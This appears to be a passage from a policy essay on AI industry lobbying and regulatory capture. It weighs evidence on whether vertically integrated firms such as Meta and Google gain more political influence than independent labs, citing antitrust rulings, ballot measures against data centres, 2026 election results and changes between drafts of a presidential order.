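A large integrated firm gives regulators more to investigate. The European Commission could act against Meta's AI assistant because Meta owns WhatsApp, whereas an independent lab has no messaging service to open to its rivals. In November 2025, however, a US judge dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's long-running case over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, ruling that Meta faced competition from TikTok and YouTube and was not a monopolist.

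Independent labs also attract inquiries. By October 2026 the FTC had sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas about safety incidents and privacy. OpenAI has also lobbied for antitrust protection that would let competing labs share information, which they might need to do if they ever agreed to slow down together.

Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026. If so, their access to the president was valuable, but it did not protect Meta from jury verdicts of negligence in California and New Mexico or from a costly settlement over children's safety in August.

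Voters are even harder to lobby. In November 2026, Crowell & Moring counted more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres. The promise of investment and jobs evidently did not persuade these communities. The measures most directly affect companies that build their own sites, although a shortage of sites would eventually affect companies that rent space too.

Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology industry, won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In a national exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

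Even majorities of this size may not be able to pass a law that the industry opposes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A company can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages. This favours anyone who benefits from the present rules, integrated or not. It also makes lobbying look more powerful than it is, because most bills would fail even without it.

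### Access or influence?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. To establish it, a researcher has to show that the industry wanted a particular decision, that the regulator would otherwise have decided differently, and that the change harmed the public. Lobbying records can help show the first, but not the other two.

A policy that benefits AI firms isn't proof that they influenced it. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, argues that the industry's spending in 2025 "paid off" when Trump signed an order in December to block state AI laws. Trump may have wanted to do so anyway. The EU's postponement of its duties for high-risk AI helped large integrated firms, but it also helped small software companies that sell recruitment tools, so the outcome alone isn't evidence of who obtained it. A firm's endorsement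 of a law doesn't prove influence either. Anthropic supported SB 53 before California enacted it, but the legislature might have passed the law without Anthropic's help.

Successive drafts of the same policy are better evidence. In May 2026, Politico published a draft presidential order that proposed a 90-day government review of the most capable models. Trump was due to sign it that month but delayed after objections from the industry and David Sacks, and the version he signed gave the government 30 days, according to PPC Land. The same administration made this change within about two weeks, which is hard to explain without the objections.

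This is strong evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture, because the companies may have had a good case that 90 days was too long. It is also little evidence about the effect of integration, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all welcomed the final order, Fortune reported.

Nvidia is the clearest example of a company with great influence and little integration. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When Huang resigned in November 2026 during a national security scandal, Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's board to take him back, and it did within 11 days. Nvidia's influence comes from its dominance of a single layer and from Huang's friendship with the president. Even so, the scandal strengthened support in Congress for tighter export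 controls.

To isolate the effect of integration, researchers could look for decisions on which integrated firms and independent labs of similar size wanted opposite outcomes. A rule requiring companies to report their internal compute use would be a good case, since it would remove an advantage that Google has over Anthropic. Researchers could also follow one company as it becomes more integrated. SpaceX became a model developer only in February 2026, and OpenAI would become more integrated if it began running its own data centres. If officials then treated either company's requests more favourably, and its size and political connections had not changed much, integration would be a plausible cause.

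Researchers would also need private drafts, emails and meeting notes to see whose wording ended up in a rule. Incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised to investigate the White House's ties to the technology industry, and from January 2027 they will be able to subpoena such records.
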